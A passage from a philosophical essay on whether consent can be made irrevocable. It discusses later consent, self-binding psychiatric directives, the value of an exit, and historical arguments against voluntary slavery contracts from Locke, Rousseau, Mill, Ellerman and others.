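Clayton might instead appeal to the fact that Jessica is glad afterwards. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, thinks that consent given after an act can justify it. The attitude that matters to him is not minding the act, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. Gratitude is different, since someone can be glad of an act and still demand compensation for it. He argues that not minding also gives ordinary consent its force, so objections to later consent either apply to earlier consent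 too or fail against both. One objection is that a person might be struck by lightning before she could consent. Chwang answers that bad luck can also mislead a surgeon about whether a patient agreed beforehand.

Sun's counterexample is a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and tells the surgeon not to do any cosmetic work. The surgeon, a good judge of what patients end up liking, does it anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. In another version, he is upset for years and then stops minding. Sun thinks the surgeon seriously wronged him in both versions, and this is surely right. If the patient decides not to sue, he gives up a complaint that he would not have had if the surgeon had had permission. Chwang tentatively suggests that later consent might be a kind of forgiveness, but forgiving someone implies that they did wrong. An arrangement that changes the person herself carries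 a further danger, because whoever controls her afterwards may be able to bring about her approval. Chwang lists the licensing of mind control among the most serious objections to his view.

### What a person can't know beforehand

So neither Jessica's instruction nor her gladness gave Clayton permission when he pushed her. Sun offers two reasons why people can't give irrevocable consent, and the first is about information.

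The more someone stands to lose by consenting, the more she needs to know. Shoppers choose a sweater more carefully if they can't return it, and irrevocable consent is like a purchase without returns. Jessica might learn all there is to know about canyon swinging by watching dozens of videos and talking to friends who were glad that someone pushed them, but she still wouldn't know enough about herself. Sun compares her to someone who tries on a dress and agrees to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year. By then, the wearer may have gained weight, become pregnant or come to dislike the style.

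Sun concludes that Jessica's consent was valid until she revoked it, because she knew enough to consent but not enough to consent irrevocably. If she had stood silently at the edge, Clayton could have relied on what she told him earlier. A patient who knows nothing about an operation, by contrast, hasn't validly consented to it at all.

Sun argues that someone can act impermissibly without being to blame if he had good reason to think he had permission. This responds to the worry that it may seem unfair to blame Clayton for Jessica's ignorance of her own feelings, which only she could have predicted. Such a reason would excuse a boyfriend who misheard, but it hardly excuses Clayton, who heard Jessica say no several times.

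But how well people can predict their own reactions varies. If Jessica had frozen on twenty cliffs, and someone had pushed her off each one at her request, she would know her own fear about as well as anyone could. Sun accepts that the argument has limited reach, because under it irrevocable consent is defective only for being uninformed, not for being irrevocable.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has raised a deeper doubt about what people can know beforehand. She calls some decisions transformative because nobody can understand their significance without having lived through them (summarised in Sakr 2025, *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*). Examples are becoming a parent, emigrating, changing religion and undergoing chemotherapy. The threshold formula requires Agnes to put a value on L, the condition of being stuck. If losing control of one's life is also transformative, she can't do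 so from experience.

Joona Räsänen has used the idea to argue that consent to abortion may be less stable than people assume. Sakr, who teaches medical law, replies that the law requires the doctor to disclose the material risks and reasonable alternatives and the patient to choose voluntarily, but doesn't require patients to foresee who they will become. People validly donate organs, undergo dangerous surgery and refuse treatment at the end of life without knowing how these decisions will change them. Sakr also points out that continuing a pregnancy is at least as unpredictable as ending one, so if unpredictability undermined consent, it would undermine both choices and most other important ones. He would rather give people who face such decisions unbiased information, counselling that doesn't steer them, and protection from coercion.

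This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can validly consent to a transformation, but it doesn't help Colin much. A kidney donor can't know what life with one kidney will be like, and she can't get the other one back, but she can call off the operation until the anaesthetic takes effect. Accepting her consent despite what she doesn't know is different from ignoring her when she changes her mind. Also, Sakr describes what the law requires, and someone who thinks moral consent requires more understanding may say the legal standard is too low.

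### The body under threat

Sun's second explanation doesn't depend on ignorance. She thinks our power to consent protects our bodily integrity as well as our autonomy. Her account of bodily integrity comes from Jonathan Herring and Jesse Wall, who regard the body as the point where a person's inner experience meets the rest of the world. Autonomy gives special weight to what someone endorses when she is calm, even if she doesn't endorse it now, while bodily integrity is about what is happening to her now, as she experiences it.

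To separate the two, Sun describes a woman who tells her family that if she is ever close to suicide, she wants medical help, even against her will. When she later has a breakdown, they commit her to a hospital, though she begs them not to. She becomes so desperate that the doctors lock her in a room alone. The family have followed her autonomous wishes, and Sun agrees that they have done the right thing overall. But they feel awful, and Sun thinks the feeling is close to guilt. Bernard Williams argued that when duties conflict, the one we rightly set aside can leave a "remainder", something that still calls for regret or an apology. On Sun's account, the family's feeling is a response to having infringed the woman's bodily integrity without her consent. If consent protected only autonomy, her pleas would have no moral weight.

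Sun concludes from this that nobody has the authority to stop her future self from protecting her own body. The same idea explains why young children, who can't make autonomous decisions, should still have some control over what others do to them.

The family's guilt is weaker evidence than Sun needs. A dentist may also feel awful if her patient weeps throughout a procedure but shakes his head whenever she offers to stop, although he hasn't withdrawn his consent. Causing distress can be enough to make a decent person feel bad, so the family's feelings don't show by themselves that they acted without permission. Sun's example of the frightened woman whose partner ignores her refusal is stronger, because hardly anyone would say that her earlier consent gave him permission and left him with only her distress to regret.

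Her conclusion also permits overriding people in more cases than "consent must be revocable" may suggest. Someone may still act against a person's present refusal for a strong enough reason, such as saving that person's life, but he can't treat her earlier consent as permission. Clayton had no such reason, since nothing terrible would have happened if Jessica had walked back to the car.

Sun confines her argument to the body, so it applies to only part of Agnes's document. If Agnes refuses at seventy-four to move into a care home, or to have an operation that Colin has arranged, her signature doesn't permit anyone to force her. The argument doesn't settle whether Colin may go on selling her shares, because Sun thinks that consent over property can be irrevocable, as when someone gives a present.

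### Why the latest answer usually wins

Dougherty asks the same question about bodies and property. Alfred makes an appointment for a friend to pierce his ear, but that morning he loses his nerve and says he has changed his mind. The friend knows that Alfred always regains his courage afterwards, but still isn't permitted to pierce the ear. Dougherty rejects the obvious explanation, that piercing it would violate Alfred's autonomy, because a person who is ruled by her own earlier decision is still ruling herself. Promises bind us to earlier decisions. For example, if Alfred promises to help someone move house, he can't cancel the promise just by saying so.

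Dougherty tries to explain why consent can be revoked by comparing what happens when people follow different rules. One rule lets a present refusal override earlier consent, while the other treats consent like a promise that can't be taken back. The second rule helps people who expect to lose their nerve and anyone who needs to make firm plans. But revocable consent lets people benefit from new evidence and from values that tend to improve with experience.

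A rule that makes consent revocable and a rule that makes it irrevocable can each reproduce much of what the other does. If consent were irrevocable, people could make it conditional on still wanting the thing when the time came. Since consent is revocable, Alfred can add a promise not to back out, and even agree to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he does. The choice between the rules therefore depends largely on which mistakes would be worse. Dougherty imagines Antonio, who is deeply in love and tells his boyfriend that he may enter Antonio's home whenever he likes. They later become bitter enemies. If consent were irrevocable, the boyfriend would still have permission to enter.

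Dougherty's strongest reason concerns evidence. After several drinks in a bar, Maria invites Daniel home for sex, intending to remain free to change her mind. At her flat, she changes her mind. Daniel only has to listen to her if her refusal settles the matter, but if her earlier consent settled it, he would have to remember exactly what she said in the bar and decide whether it was unconditional. He might make an honest mistake about this, or pretend to have made one, and a court would find it harder to convict him.

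Some binding contracts are exceptions. A landlord who has let a flat for a year can't evict the tenant on a whim. Dougherty thinks that such consent should be irrevocable when the other party relies heavily on it and the person who gave it loses relatively little by being bound. We value flexibility much more in contracts that control a person, such as indentured servitude. Agnes's clause does poorly on this test because Colin would lose little if she took back control of her affairs, while she would lose control of her money and home if she couldn't.

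Dougherty also makes an exception for refusals that are "ill-formed" because the person is not in a suitable state of mind. If the Sirens have driven Odysseus mad, his crew can ignore his orders. More controversially, Dougherty says a surgeon may plausibly continue operating on a patient who agreed to surgery without anaesthetic and now, overwhelmed by pain and fear, asks her to stop.

The philosopher Andy Egan devised a harder case, in which "Subtle Sirens" leave their listeners perfectly rational. Their song only changes what Odysseus wants, so that he would calmly prefer a life of listening to it over going home to his wife and son. Dougherty thinks that the crew must now untie him, since they are holding a rational man against his will. Many people disagree. At a philosophy conference where Dougherty discussed the case, the audience voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him tied up.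 (Dougherty describes the change in Odysseus as temporary. Sun retells the case with a permanent change, which makes it easier to justify letting him go.)

Sun and Dougherty therefore agree about most refusals but disagree about cases where fear or pain has disturbed the person's judgement. Sun regards the surgeon's carrying on as a violation, even if the patient agreed beforehand and will be glad afterwards. Pain and fear are among the best reasons for wanting someone to stop. If stopping halfway would kill the patient, the danger to her life may justify finishing the operation, but her earlier consent does not.

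Dougherty's own case for the rule, that it leaves little room for error or excuses, gives some support to Sun. If frightened people's refusals don't count, Daniel can say that Maria was too upset to know what she wanted. Dougherty replies in effect that people who are together can usually tell whether one of them is of sound mind. But the person who wants to go ahead is badly placed to judge that, so the exception is much safer if somebody independent has to decide.

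### Parfit's nobleman

Jessica expected to be too frightened to think clearly, but other people expect to think clearly and care about different things than they do now. Sun discusses Derek Parfit's example of a young nobleman with socialist ideals, who will one day inherit a fortune and wants it to go to the peasants. Because he suspects that he will become more conservative with age, he signs a document that will give the money away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, whatever he says later. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should regard the man asking her to revoke it as "his corrupted later self".

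In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she may plausibly see herself as committed to two different people, the young man she made the promise to and the husband now asking her to break it. Sun says we can understand her dilemma without believing that they are literally two people. She cites Nietzsche's view that a person has the authority to make commitments only if he can answer for his own future. She argues that because the husband's plea carries weight, the young man cannot have had full authority to bind his older self. If he had, his wife could simply have kept her promise.

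This inference is too quick, because a duty can still matter when a stronger one overrides it, as Sun herself says about the family who committed a relative to hospital. So the older man's plea might carry moral weight for his wife even though the younger man had the right to bind him. The example does suggest that the older self also has a claim to speak for the nobleman. When the young man calls his later self corrupt, he is expressing his present values, and the older man could say just as confidently that he has outgrown them.

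A workable view has to let people commit their later selves to some things, so it doesn't help to take the two-person description literally. Dougherty considers the idea that each stage of someone's life is a separate moral being who can consent only for itself. If that were so, the woman with the tattoo would have marked somebody else's skin without permission, and nobody could make a promise that bound them the following year. The nobleman's authority over his inheritance may therefore be real but limited.

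If Agnes at seventy-four is thinking clearly and has come to value independence more, she resembles the older nobleman. Dougherty would regard her refusal as well-formed. The clause might still bind her as a contract, but Colin couldn't defend it by saying that the real Agnes was the one at sixty-eight.

### Directives that ask doctors not to listen

Sun ends with the objection that if consent is always revocable, we can never ask others to help us do what we want to do but can't make ourselves do. She answers it only in part. She suspects that we often wrong people by pushing them towards their own goals, even when they are grateful. She adds that there is something undesirable about relying on other people to carry out our will, and that what Jessica really wanted was to jump. This may be enough for canyon swinging, but some people with severe mental illness have more at stake and can't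 solve the problem by trying harder.

A person with bipolar disorder may know from past episodes that when she becomes manic she will refuse treatment, spend her savings and wreck her friendships. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, she agrees in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under conditions she sets. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, an interview study from Germany, distinguishes these directives from ordinary psychiatric ones partly in that the patient cannot revoke them in the circumstances they were written for. They are the strongest practical case for binding consent, because the people who want them have often lived through the situation they are consenting to.

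The Netherlands has regulated self-binding directives by law since 2008 and revised its rules in 2020. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), a patient aged sixteen or over draws up the directive with the professional treating her, and an independent physician checks that she has the capacity to make it. She specifies when doctors should treat her against her will, what treatment they should give, how long it may last and when they must stop. She must also name a contact person and say how long the directive remains valid (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*). Before anyone can treat her involuntarily under the directive, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise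 the treatment. She can amend or revoke the directive only by meeting the same conditions that applied when she made it, so she can cancel it once she has recovered but normally not during a crisis.

Other countries give patients less power to bind themselves. In Germany, a patient's advance refusal of psychiatric treatment binds doctors even if she has been committed to a hospital, but she can't instruct them to treat her by force under conditions she chooses. Swiss patients can consent in advance to coercive measures, but once a patient is involuntarily committed, doctors only have to consider her directive, not follow it. England and Wales had no specific legal provision for self-binding directives in 2023. Scholten and colleagues describe a proposal under which a patient could use an advance directive to request an assessment under the Mental Health Act when particular symptoms appeared.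 Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that she needed to be in hospital.

The largest study of what patients think, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in late 2017. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against it. The researchers also studied the written reasons of 565 respondents, of whom 82% were in favour, 7% ambivalent and 12% opposed.

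Among the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 (89%) mentioned distorted thinking during illness. Many described a definite change, after which their decisions no longer reflected what they wanted. One, who had given staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote that "it gives back the power to me". Many opponents had also experienced severe illness, since 57% had been in hospital, compared with 63% of supporters. Twenty-six of the 65 opponents believed their thinking when unwell was still valid, and one respondent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human."

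These figures are probably not a reliable guide to how common such opinions are among patients generally. The charity emailed about 20,000 people, and only 5.6% completed this questionnaire or a parallel one for carers. Respondents first read that some people thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, which may have nudged them towards agreement. They were then asked whether doctors should respect an advance care plan that the patient no longer agreed with, so some may have been thinking of plans to refuse treatment or stay at home. But the survey undermines the assumption that patients see all involuntary treatment as a violation. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for involuntary treatment to be abolished completely, while also supporting people's right to plan in advance.

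For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of legally enforceable directives: seven Dutch patients who had one, thirteen professionals and one policy expert. The interviews took place between February 2020 and October 2021. Most of the patients and professionals said the main benefit was greater autonomy. The interviewees also valued earlier treatment and thought a directive could make compulsion unnecessary, since it reminded patients of what they had wanted and led some to accept care voluntarily. The researchers found the patients through the professionals who treated them, so they were less likely to hear from anyone who had come to hate the arrangement. Very few Dutch patients complete a directive, and doctors rarely use one to provide compulsory care.

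When Scholten and colleagues compared studies from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, they found that patients and professionals seldom worried about whether a past self could bind a present one. They worried more about undue influence from relatives, outdated instructions, and whether staff could find the document in an emergency. But one of their practical concerns, when to act on a directive, raises the philosophical problem again. Directives are most useful at the first signs of an episode, before the patient has done much damage, but she may still be competent to refuse then. Scholten and colleagues accept that overriding a competent refusal would be impermissible. The Dutch procedure can take more than four weeks, which helps prevent acting too early but often means acting too late.

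Sun could accept nearly all of this and still deny that the patient has consented to what happens in the crisis. On her view, doctors may be right to treat a patient who is begging them to stop, but they owe the patient something afterwards, perhaps an apology. Dougherty could say that the doctors had the patient's permission all along, because her refusal was ill-formed. Many of the British respondents would side with Dougherty, and they have a strong claim to be heard because the refusals in question are their own. Their wish to be bound makes it much clearer what they would lose if they were denied the power to bind themselves, though it doesn't prove that they have that power.

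Even on Dougherty's view, the directives support only a limited kind of binding. They apply to an episode that will normally end, and they are meant to restore the patient's judgement. Agnes's clause would hold her to her decision while she was fully competent, would never expire, and does not need a judge's approval. A slavery contract, which tries to bind someone for life, is even further from what these patients are asking for.

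### What an exit is worth

Keeping a way out has a value that can be calculated. Suppose an arrangement lasts for two periods of a year each. With probability 0.7 it is good and gives Agnes +10 a year compared with managing on her own. With probability 0.3 it is bad and gives her −20 a year. She can't tell which it is until the first year is over. The expected value of each year is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 7 − 6 = 1,

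so an arrangement that binds her for both years is worth 2. If she can leave after the first year at no cost, she stays in the good arrangement and collects 20, and she leaves the bad one after losing 20. The arrangement is then worth

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−20) = 14 − 6 = 8.

The right to stop adds 6 to the expected value, which is the 0.3 chance of needing it multiplied by the loss of 20 she would avoid by leaving. With these payoffs, a binding arrangement is worth entering only if the chance that it turns out badly is below one in three, but that limit rises to one in two if she can leave after a year. If leaving itself makes her worse off by c, the arrangement is worth 8 − 0.3c, until c reaches 20 and leaving is no better than staying.

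This assumes that Agnes uses the exit perfectly. Let r be the probability that she leaves if the arrangement is bad, and w the probability that she leaves if it is good. Leaving a bad arrangement saves her 20, and leaving a good one costs her 10, so the expected value becomes

2 + (0.3 × 20)r − (0.7 × 10)w = 2 + 6r − 7w.

With r = 1 and w = 0, this gives 8 again. But someone who would always leave, even if the arrangement was good, gets only 1, less than if she were bound. A patient who expects to refuse all treatment whenever she is manic is in a similar position, and she can reasonably want her doctors to ignore those refusals. For most people in most arrangements, w is low enough that the exit is well worth having.

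### When she can't leave, or no longer wants to

An exit is worth nothing to Agnes if she never uses it in a bad arrangement, whether because she can't leave or because she no longer wants to. If r and w are both zero, the arrangement is worth 2, the same as if it were binding, even if she has a written right to end it at any time.

An exit can also work most of the time and still be of little use. Suppose Agnes could always get out of a good arrangement, but could get out of a bad one only one time in three, because a dishonest Colin would intercept her letters and change her passwords. She could leave in 80% of all cases, but the exit would be worth only 2 instead of 6, because it would usually fail when she needed it. A sensible person in her position would therefore ask whether she could leave if Colin turned out to be dishonest.

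If Colin stops her from withdrawing her consent, he can't rely on the fact that she hasn't withdrawn it. He caused her silence, so it isn't evidence of what she has decided. This argument extends Dougherty's principle about doctors who fail to disclose a risk.

Illness is more difficult, because nobody may be at fault. A surgeon can rely for several hours on the consent of an unconscious patient, who agreed to be unconscious and will soon wake up. It is much less plausible that Agnes's consent at sixty-eight covers everything Colin does for ten years after her memory fails. But if his permission ended as soon as she became unable to withdraw it, she would lose his help just when she began to need it, which can't be what she wanted. The Dutch rules suggest a compromise. Agnes could let Colin's authority continue through her illness but give someone else, such as her niece or a court, the power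 to end it. She could also set a date after which his authority would lapse unless that person or court renewed it. How much weight her earlier wishes should have if she develops dementia is a further problem. If she struggles when carers try to move her, then under Sun's argument her resistance has weight whether or not she can still follow a bank statement.

Finally, Agnes may be able to leave but not want to. She is then like Odysseus in the Subtle Sirens case if he had reached the island and were living there happily. If his rational refusal to stay tied up counts even though the song produced it, it seems his rational contentment on the island should count too. But Sun sets a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it, which is a reason to treat refusal and contentment differently. Someone whose refusal we wrongly accept usually misses out on something, but if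 we wrongly accept her contentment as consent, we may leave her under the control of the person who produced it.

So if Agnes says at seventy-four that she is happy to have no say, and Colin has spent years encouraging her to feel that way, a friend should find out whether she knows she could take her affairs back, and whether she has any idea how she would manage if she did. If she understands all this and still wants to stay, it would be hard to justify removing her for the sake of the woman who signed the document. That earlier Agnes has no more right to overrule her than the young nobleman had to dismiss his older self as corrupt. If she doesn't understand it, Colin can't treat her happiness as permission, though she may well be happy.

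## Selling or wagering one's liberty

A person who sells herself into slavery agrees to lose her autonomy, not just to risk losing it. The loss starts at once, and if she changes her mind, other people will force her to carry on. She keeps the capacity to govern herself but loses the right to do so, along with the options and standing she would need. If consent can make even this permissible, Agnes will struggle to find anything wrong with her milder arrangement with Colin. If it can't, the reason it fails for slavery may or may not apply to her arrangement.

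The economist and philosopher David Ellerman, in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, traces the idea of voluntary slavery to Roman law. Justinian's sixth-century code says that a free person over twenty can become a slave by letting someone sell him so that he can share the price. Historians usually read this rule as a penalty for fraud, since the man often meant to prove afterwards that he was free. Later writers argued that the other routes into slavery also involved agreements. Hobbes thought that a defeated soldier who submits to avoid death has covenanted to obey. Pufendorf stretched the idea of an agreement much further, holding that a child born to a slave owed his master a lifetime of work for the food he ate before he could earn his keep.

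Suppose a carpenter called Ned signs a document making a landowner his master for life. The law could respond in at least three ways. It could make the signing a crime, ignore the document and let Ned work for the landowner only as long as he likes, or send constables to bring him back if he leaves. Ned is a slave only if someone may bring him back. Many arguments against slavery contracts are really arguments against enforcing them, though the people who make them don't always say so.

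### Locke and the power one lacks

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1690) that a man can't consent to the absolute power of someone who may kill him at will, because nobody can give away more power than he has, and a man has no power over his own life.

Locke believed that we lack this power because we belong to God, who made us. Someone who thinks that people may end their own lives will reply that Ned has the power and can therefore pass it on. That doesn't follow, even if we set the theology aside, because Ned may be entitled to do something to himself without being able to authorise others to do it to him whenever they like. McMahan, for instance, thinks it generally wrong to kill a willing opponent in a duel. Locke's principle that we can't give what we don't have is surely correct, but it doesn't establish which powers we have.

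The argument also rules out very little. Locke adds that if an agreement limits the master's power, the relation isn't slavery. He accepts that people in ancient Israel sold themselves, but only into what he calls "drudgery", since the master could not kill the servant and had to free a servant whose eye or tooth he knocked out. The jurist William Blackstone likewise condemned Roman slavery but accepted that a master could have a right to someone's service for life, which he compared to a very long apprenticeship.

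Ellerman regards "drudgery" as a euphemism, and he has a point. If Ned must obey the landowner for the rest of his life, a rule against maiming him still leaves him very little say over how he lives. Locke's argument would invalidate Ned's contract if it let the landowner kill him, but not if that clause were removed.

### Rousseau and the missing payment

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected that a slave gets nothing in return for his liberty. Suppose the landowner pays Ned £50,000 on Monday and becomes his owner on Tuesday. The landowner now owns everything Ned has, including the £50,000. Rousseau thought that an agreement entirely at one party's expense was no agreement, and that anyone who gave himself away for nothing must be out of his mind.

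Ned can avoid this problem by spending the money on Monday. If he pays for an operation his daughter needs, he has received what he wanted, and the landowner can't take it back. People can also validly give things away, so a lack of payment can't be what makes the contract invalid.

Rousseau's better objection is that a contract for absolute authority on one side and unlimited obedience on the other leaves the master owing nothing. Ned can't complain that the landowner has broken their agreement if he stops feeding him, because a slave has no claims against his master. This shows that it is strange to call absolute slavery a contract. But Locke's servant, who goes free if he loses a tooth, has at least one claim against his master, and a careful drafter could give Ned several more.

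### What Mill objected to

John Stuart Mill thought that society should leave a competent adult's choices alone unless they harm others, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he refused to extend this principle to selling oneself into slavery. He gave two reasons, which are easy to confuse with each other.

One reason concerns evidence. Someone's voluntary choice of a way of life is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least endurable. A man who stays in a hard job gives a little more of this evidence each day he goes to work, but once Ned is a slave, his going to work shows only that he can't leave.

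The other reason is that we let people dispose of their own lives out of respect for their liberty, and a person who sells himself gives up all future use of it. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". That doesn't follow from logic alone, since a right to spend your money includes the right to spend all of it, even though you'll have nothing left to spend. To rule out the sale, Mill needs to add that liberty is valuable enough to protect even from the person who holds it, which is close to the kind of interference he opposes everywhere else.

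The argument from evidence is therefore more promising, but it raises the question of why the evidence stops in the case of slavery. Most interpreters have pointed to slavery's permanence. The philosopher C. L. Ten, for example, thought that if the servitude lasted for a limited period and the servant could recover his liberty at intervals, the contract wouldn't differ radically from others that restrict people's freedom.

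Schwan (2013), in *J. S. Mill on Coolie Labour and Voluntary Slavery*, points out a difficulty for this reading. Mill also objected in his letters to voluntary "coolie" contracts, which he considered a form of slavery even though they were temporary. ("Coolie" was the usual term for Asian indentured labourers, and is now offensive.)

*The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century* (Hui and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a system in which Indian labourers signed a contract before leaving home. They received accommodation, food, a promised return passage, and a fixed wage of between 8 and 20 shillings a month. They could not change employers or move elsewhere until their term ended. About two million Indians emigrated to the colonies between 1834 and 1917.

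Mill objected to Chinese labour of this kind in the United States, where the law didn't treat the length of the contract as decisive either. An 1869 editorial in Harper's Weekly cited a statute against shipping coolies to be sold as servants "for any term of years or for any time whatever".

Mill probably objected to slavery and indenture because people couldn't leave, however long the term. If he had objected only to permanence, he should have accepted a five-year indenture. He may have doubted that the labourers had really agreed, since recruiters lied to some of them and others were close to starving, but that doesn't explain why he objected to the voluntary contracts too. He says that the slave's position lacks the presumption in its favour that his "voluntarily remaining in it" would provide. A labourer who can be jailed for walking off a plantation isn't voluntarily remaining there,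 even on his second day, any more than a slave is in his thirtieth year. Shortly after the passage on slavery, Mill adds that people should perhaps have some freedom to go back on any contract except one about money.

Hui and Kambhampati support this reading. They draw on the historian Robert Steinfeld's distinction between two kinds of freedom at work. One includes the freedom to bind one's labour irrevocably, even under threat of criminal punishment, while the other is the freedom to leave. They say Mill argued against the first. On this view, a slavery contract is much worse than an indenture because it is permanent, but both are objectionable for the same reason.

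The main problem with this reading is that it also condemns many other agreements, such as a four-year enlistment that a soldier can't quit after a month. Mill's defenders would probably say that an army holds soldiers to their terms to protect other people, so the soldier's consent isn't the only justification. A sugar planter who holds workers to their terms can't give that reason.

### Future choices and deep autonomy

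Gerald Dworkin, whose theory of autonomous desires came up earlier, drew a different lesson from Mill. He thought the main reason for not allowing slavery contracts is to preserve a person's liberty to make future choices. From this he derived the narrow principle that paternalism is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts. He also used this principle to defend compulsory seat belts and motorcycle helmets.

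This explains why a lifetime of servitude seems worse than five years of it, but it makes the objection depend on the amount of freedom involved, so the objection would not rule out every sale. A condemned prisoner who is offered slavery instead of execution, for example, will have more choices ahead of him if he accepts.

In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, the philosopher Andrew Sneddon (2001) thinks Dworkin defended the wrong value. Freedom matters, in his view, because it serves autonomy, which comes in two forms. Shallow autonomy is acting on desires one wants to have. Someone who wants coffee, and is happy to want it, has shallow autonomy when she drinks it. Deep autonomy is working out which desires and values are worth having and directing one's life accordingly. A patient who leaves her treatment to her doctor gives up some shallow autonomy, but this may serve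 her deep autonomy if it keeps her well enough to live as she has decided. Sneddon holds that deep autonomy should take priority when the two conflict. Ned may exercise shallow autonomy when he signs, but he is trying to give up his right to deep autonomy.

Sneddon also argues that the attempt fails, because a person's right to rule himself rests on his capacity for the reflection that deep autonomy involves, and the right can't change unless the underlying facts change. Ned has the same brain on Tuesday as on Monday, so he has the same right, and a master who treats him as property is treating an equal as an inferior for no reason. Suicide is different, according to Sneddon, because it destroys the capacity along with the right. He therefore rejects Richard Doerflinger's argument that anyone who opposes voluntary slavery should also oppose assisted suicide.

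Ned might reply that signing the document is a new fact. His brain was also the same before and after he sold his house, yet he no longer has the right to live there. Sneddon allows that further facts can make a moral difference, so he has to show that an agreement isn't one of them, which is the point in dispute. Also, if Ned took a drug that destroyed his capacity to plan his life, Sneddon would lose his reason for saying that Ned still had the right to do so, even though Ned would be worse off than before. Sneddon would need another argument to condemn taking the drug.

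### What a slave cannot hand over

Ellerman starts from what Ned could transfer. The landowner can do the sawing if Ned hands over his saw, but if Ned hands over himself, he still has to decide whether to obey each order. Ellerman traces this idea to the Stoics. Seneca wrote that a master has power over a slave's body but not his mind. Reformation writers revived the idea and applied it to religious belief. Martin Luther wrote that nobody can believe for another person, any more than he can go to hell for him. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson turned the idea into a general test. We can effectively transfer our goods, but we can't change our judgements to suit someone else, so the right of private judgement is inalienable. Hegel argued similarly that a person can withdraw his will from a thing and leave it for someone else, but can't withdraw it from himself.

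Ellerman's best illustration is crime, because a hired criminal does not become a mere tool of his employer. If the landowner orders Ned to burn down a neighbour's barn and Ned does it, both are guilty. Courts in the American slave states held slaves responsible in the same way. One judge wrote that slaves were persons when they committed crimes but things in civil acts such as making contracts. Ellerman concludes that a contract is void if it gives a person the legal status of a thing, because he remains a person whatever he signs.

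This argument applies even if the slave's consent has no flaw. Ellerman accepts that someone might genuinely agree, and mentions Betty's Case (1857), in which a Massachusetts court declared a woman from Tennessee free and she chose to go back with her owners. He would also reject the reply that such a choice proves mental incompetence.

The argument has a gap, however. Ned can't transfer his agency, but he may still be able to bind himself to use it as the landowner directs. If the contract requires him to obey, he can fulfil it by obeying. Suppose he remains a person in law, able to sue and responsible for his crimes, but owes the landowner his labour for life. Ellerman could say that a duty of obedience already treats Ned as an instrument, but then the argument seems to condemn ordinary jobs too. The economist James Mill, John Stuart's father, observed that an employer buys a person's labour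 for a day or a year, whereas a slave owner buys all of it at once. A modern writer using the name J. Philmore, whom Ellerman quotes, accepts that any decisive critique of voluntary slavery would also apply to employment. Most people would rather look for a difference between the two, and the obvious one is that an employee can resign.

The argument may still apply to Agnes. Ellerman's other example is coverture, the old form of marriage in which the law suspended the wife's separate legal existence and put her under her husband's protection. He says that guardianship is appropriate for children or people with dementia, but that a wife under coverture was neither. Coverture was objectionable even when the bride was willing. If Agnes is clear-headed at seventy-four and Colin's clause still prevents her from managing her own money, she is in a similar position, because the clause treats her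 as a ward in matters of money even though she remains a person in most other respects.

### The case for letting people sell themselves

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether a free system would allow someone to sell himself into slavery, and answered, "I believe that it would." If someone owns himself, it seems he should be able to sell himself, as he could anything else he owns. Walter Block, another libertarian, says the only problem with real slavery was that it was compulsory.

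The case for letting Ned sell his liberty is stronger than its conclusion suggests. People who want to protect him from his own decision have to explain why he may climb dangerous mountains or give his savings to a cult. Preventing the sale also deprives him of a way to raise money. The economist Frank Knight complained that workers can't borrow against their future labour, because no court will enforce a contract to deliver it. A landowner can mortgage his fields, but Ned has no asset except himself. If his daughter needs an operation now, the law that protects his liberty may stop him from paying for it.

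Ellerman replies with a story about a libertarian who envies how well his rich neighbour's dogs are treated. He contracts to become one of them in return for several walks a day and a good piece of meat for dinner. Nozick's legal system would let him sleep in the doghouse, but if the neighbour gets bored and has him put down, that is murder. The story shows that a contract can't turn a man into a dog, but Nozick could consistently forbid the killing and still let the neighbour keep the man on a lead. Ellerman adds that Nozick reportedly admitted in later life that some rights should be inalienable.

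If Ned could walk out on Wednesday, he wouldn't have sold himself, so to allow the sale Nozick needs to show that someone may drag him back. Self-ownership doesn't settle this. *Voluntary enslavement* (2013) quotes a libertarian passage that starts from the same idea and reaches the opposite conclusion, that a man can't make enforceable contracts about his future personal actions because his ownership of himself is inalienable. The passage applies this to marriage as well.

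Stephen Kershnar (2003), in *A liberal argument for slavery*, defends slavery contracts more carefully. He breaks the contract into two waivers: the would-be slave waives his right not to be enslaved and his right not to provide someone with a benefit. Kershnar argues that a person can waive each right, and that voluntarily waiving both together violates no right. Since liberals presume in favour of freedom of contract, he argues, they should permit the agreement. He denies that such consent must be involuntary or irrational, or that the contract is logically impossible to fulfil. He also thinks bad consequences are not enough for a liberal to forbid it.

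The second waiver is easy to accept, because people often work for nothing, but volunteers can stop. If Ned can also withdraw his first waiver, he has agreed only to serve the landowner until he changes his mind. To become a slave, he would have to waive his power to change his mind. Kershnar could say that waiving the right not to be enslaved includes this, but then his first premise contains everything his opponents deny.

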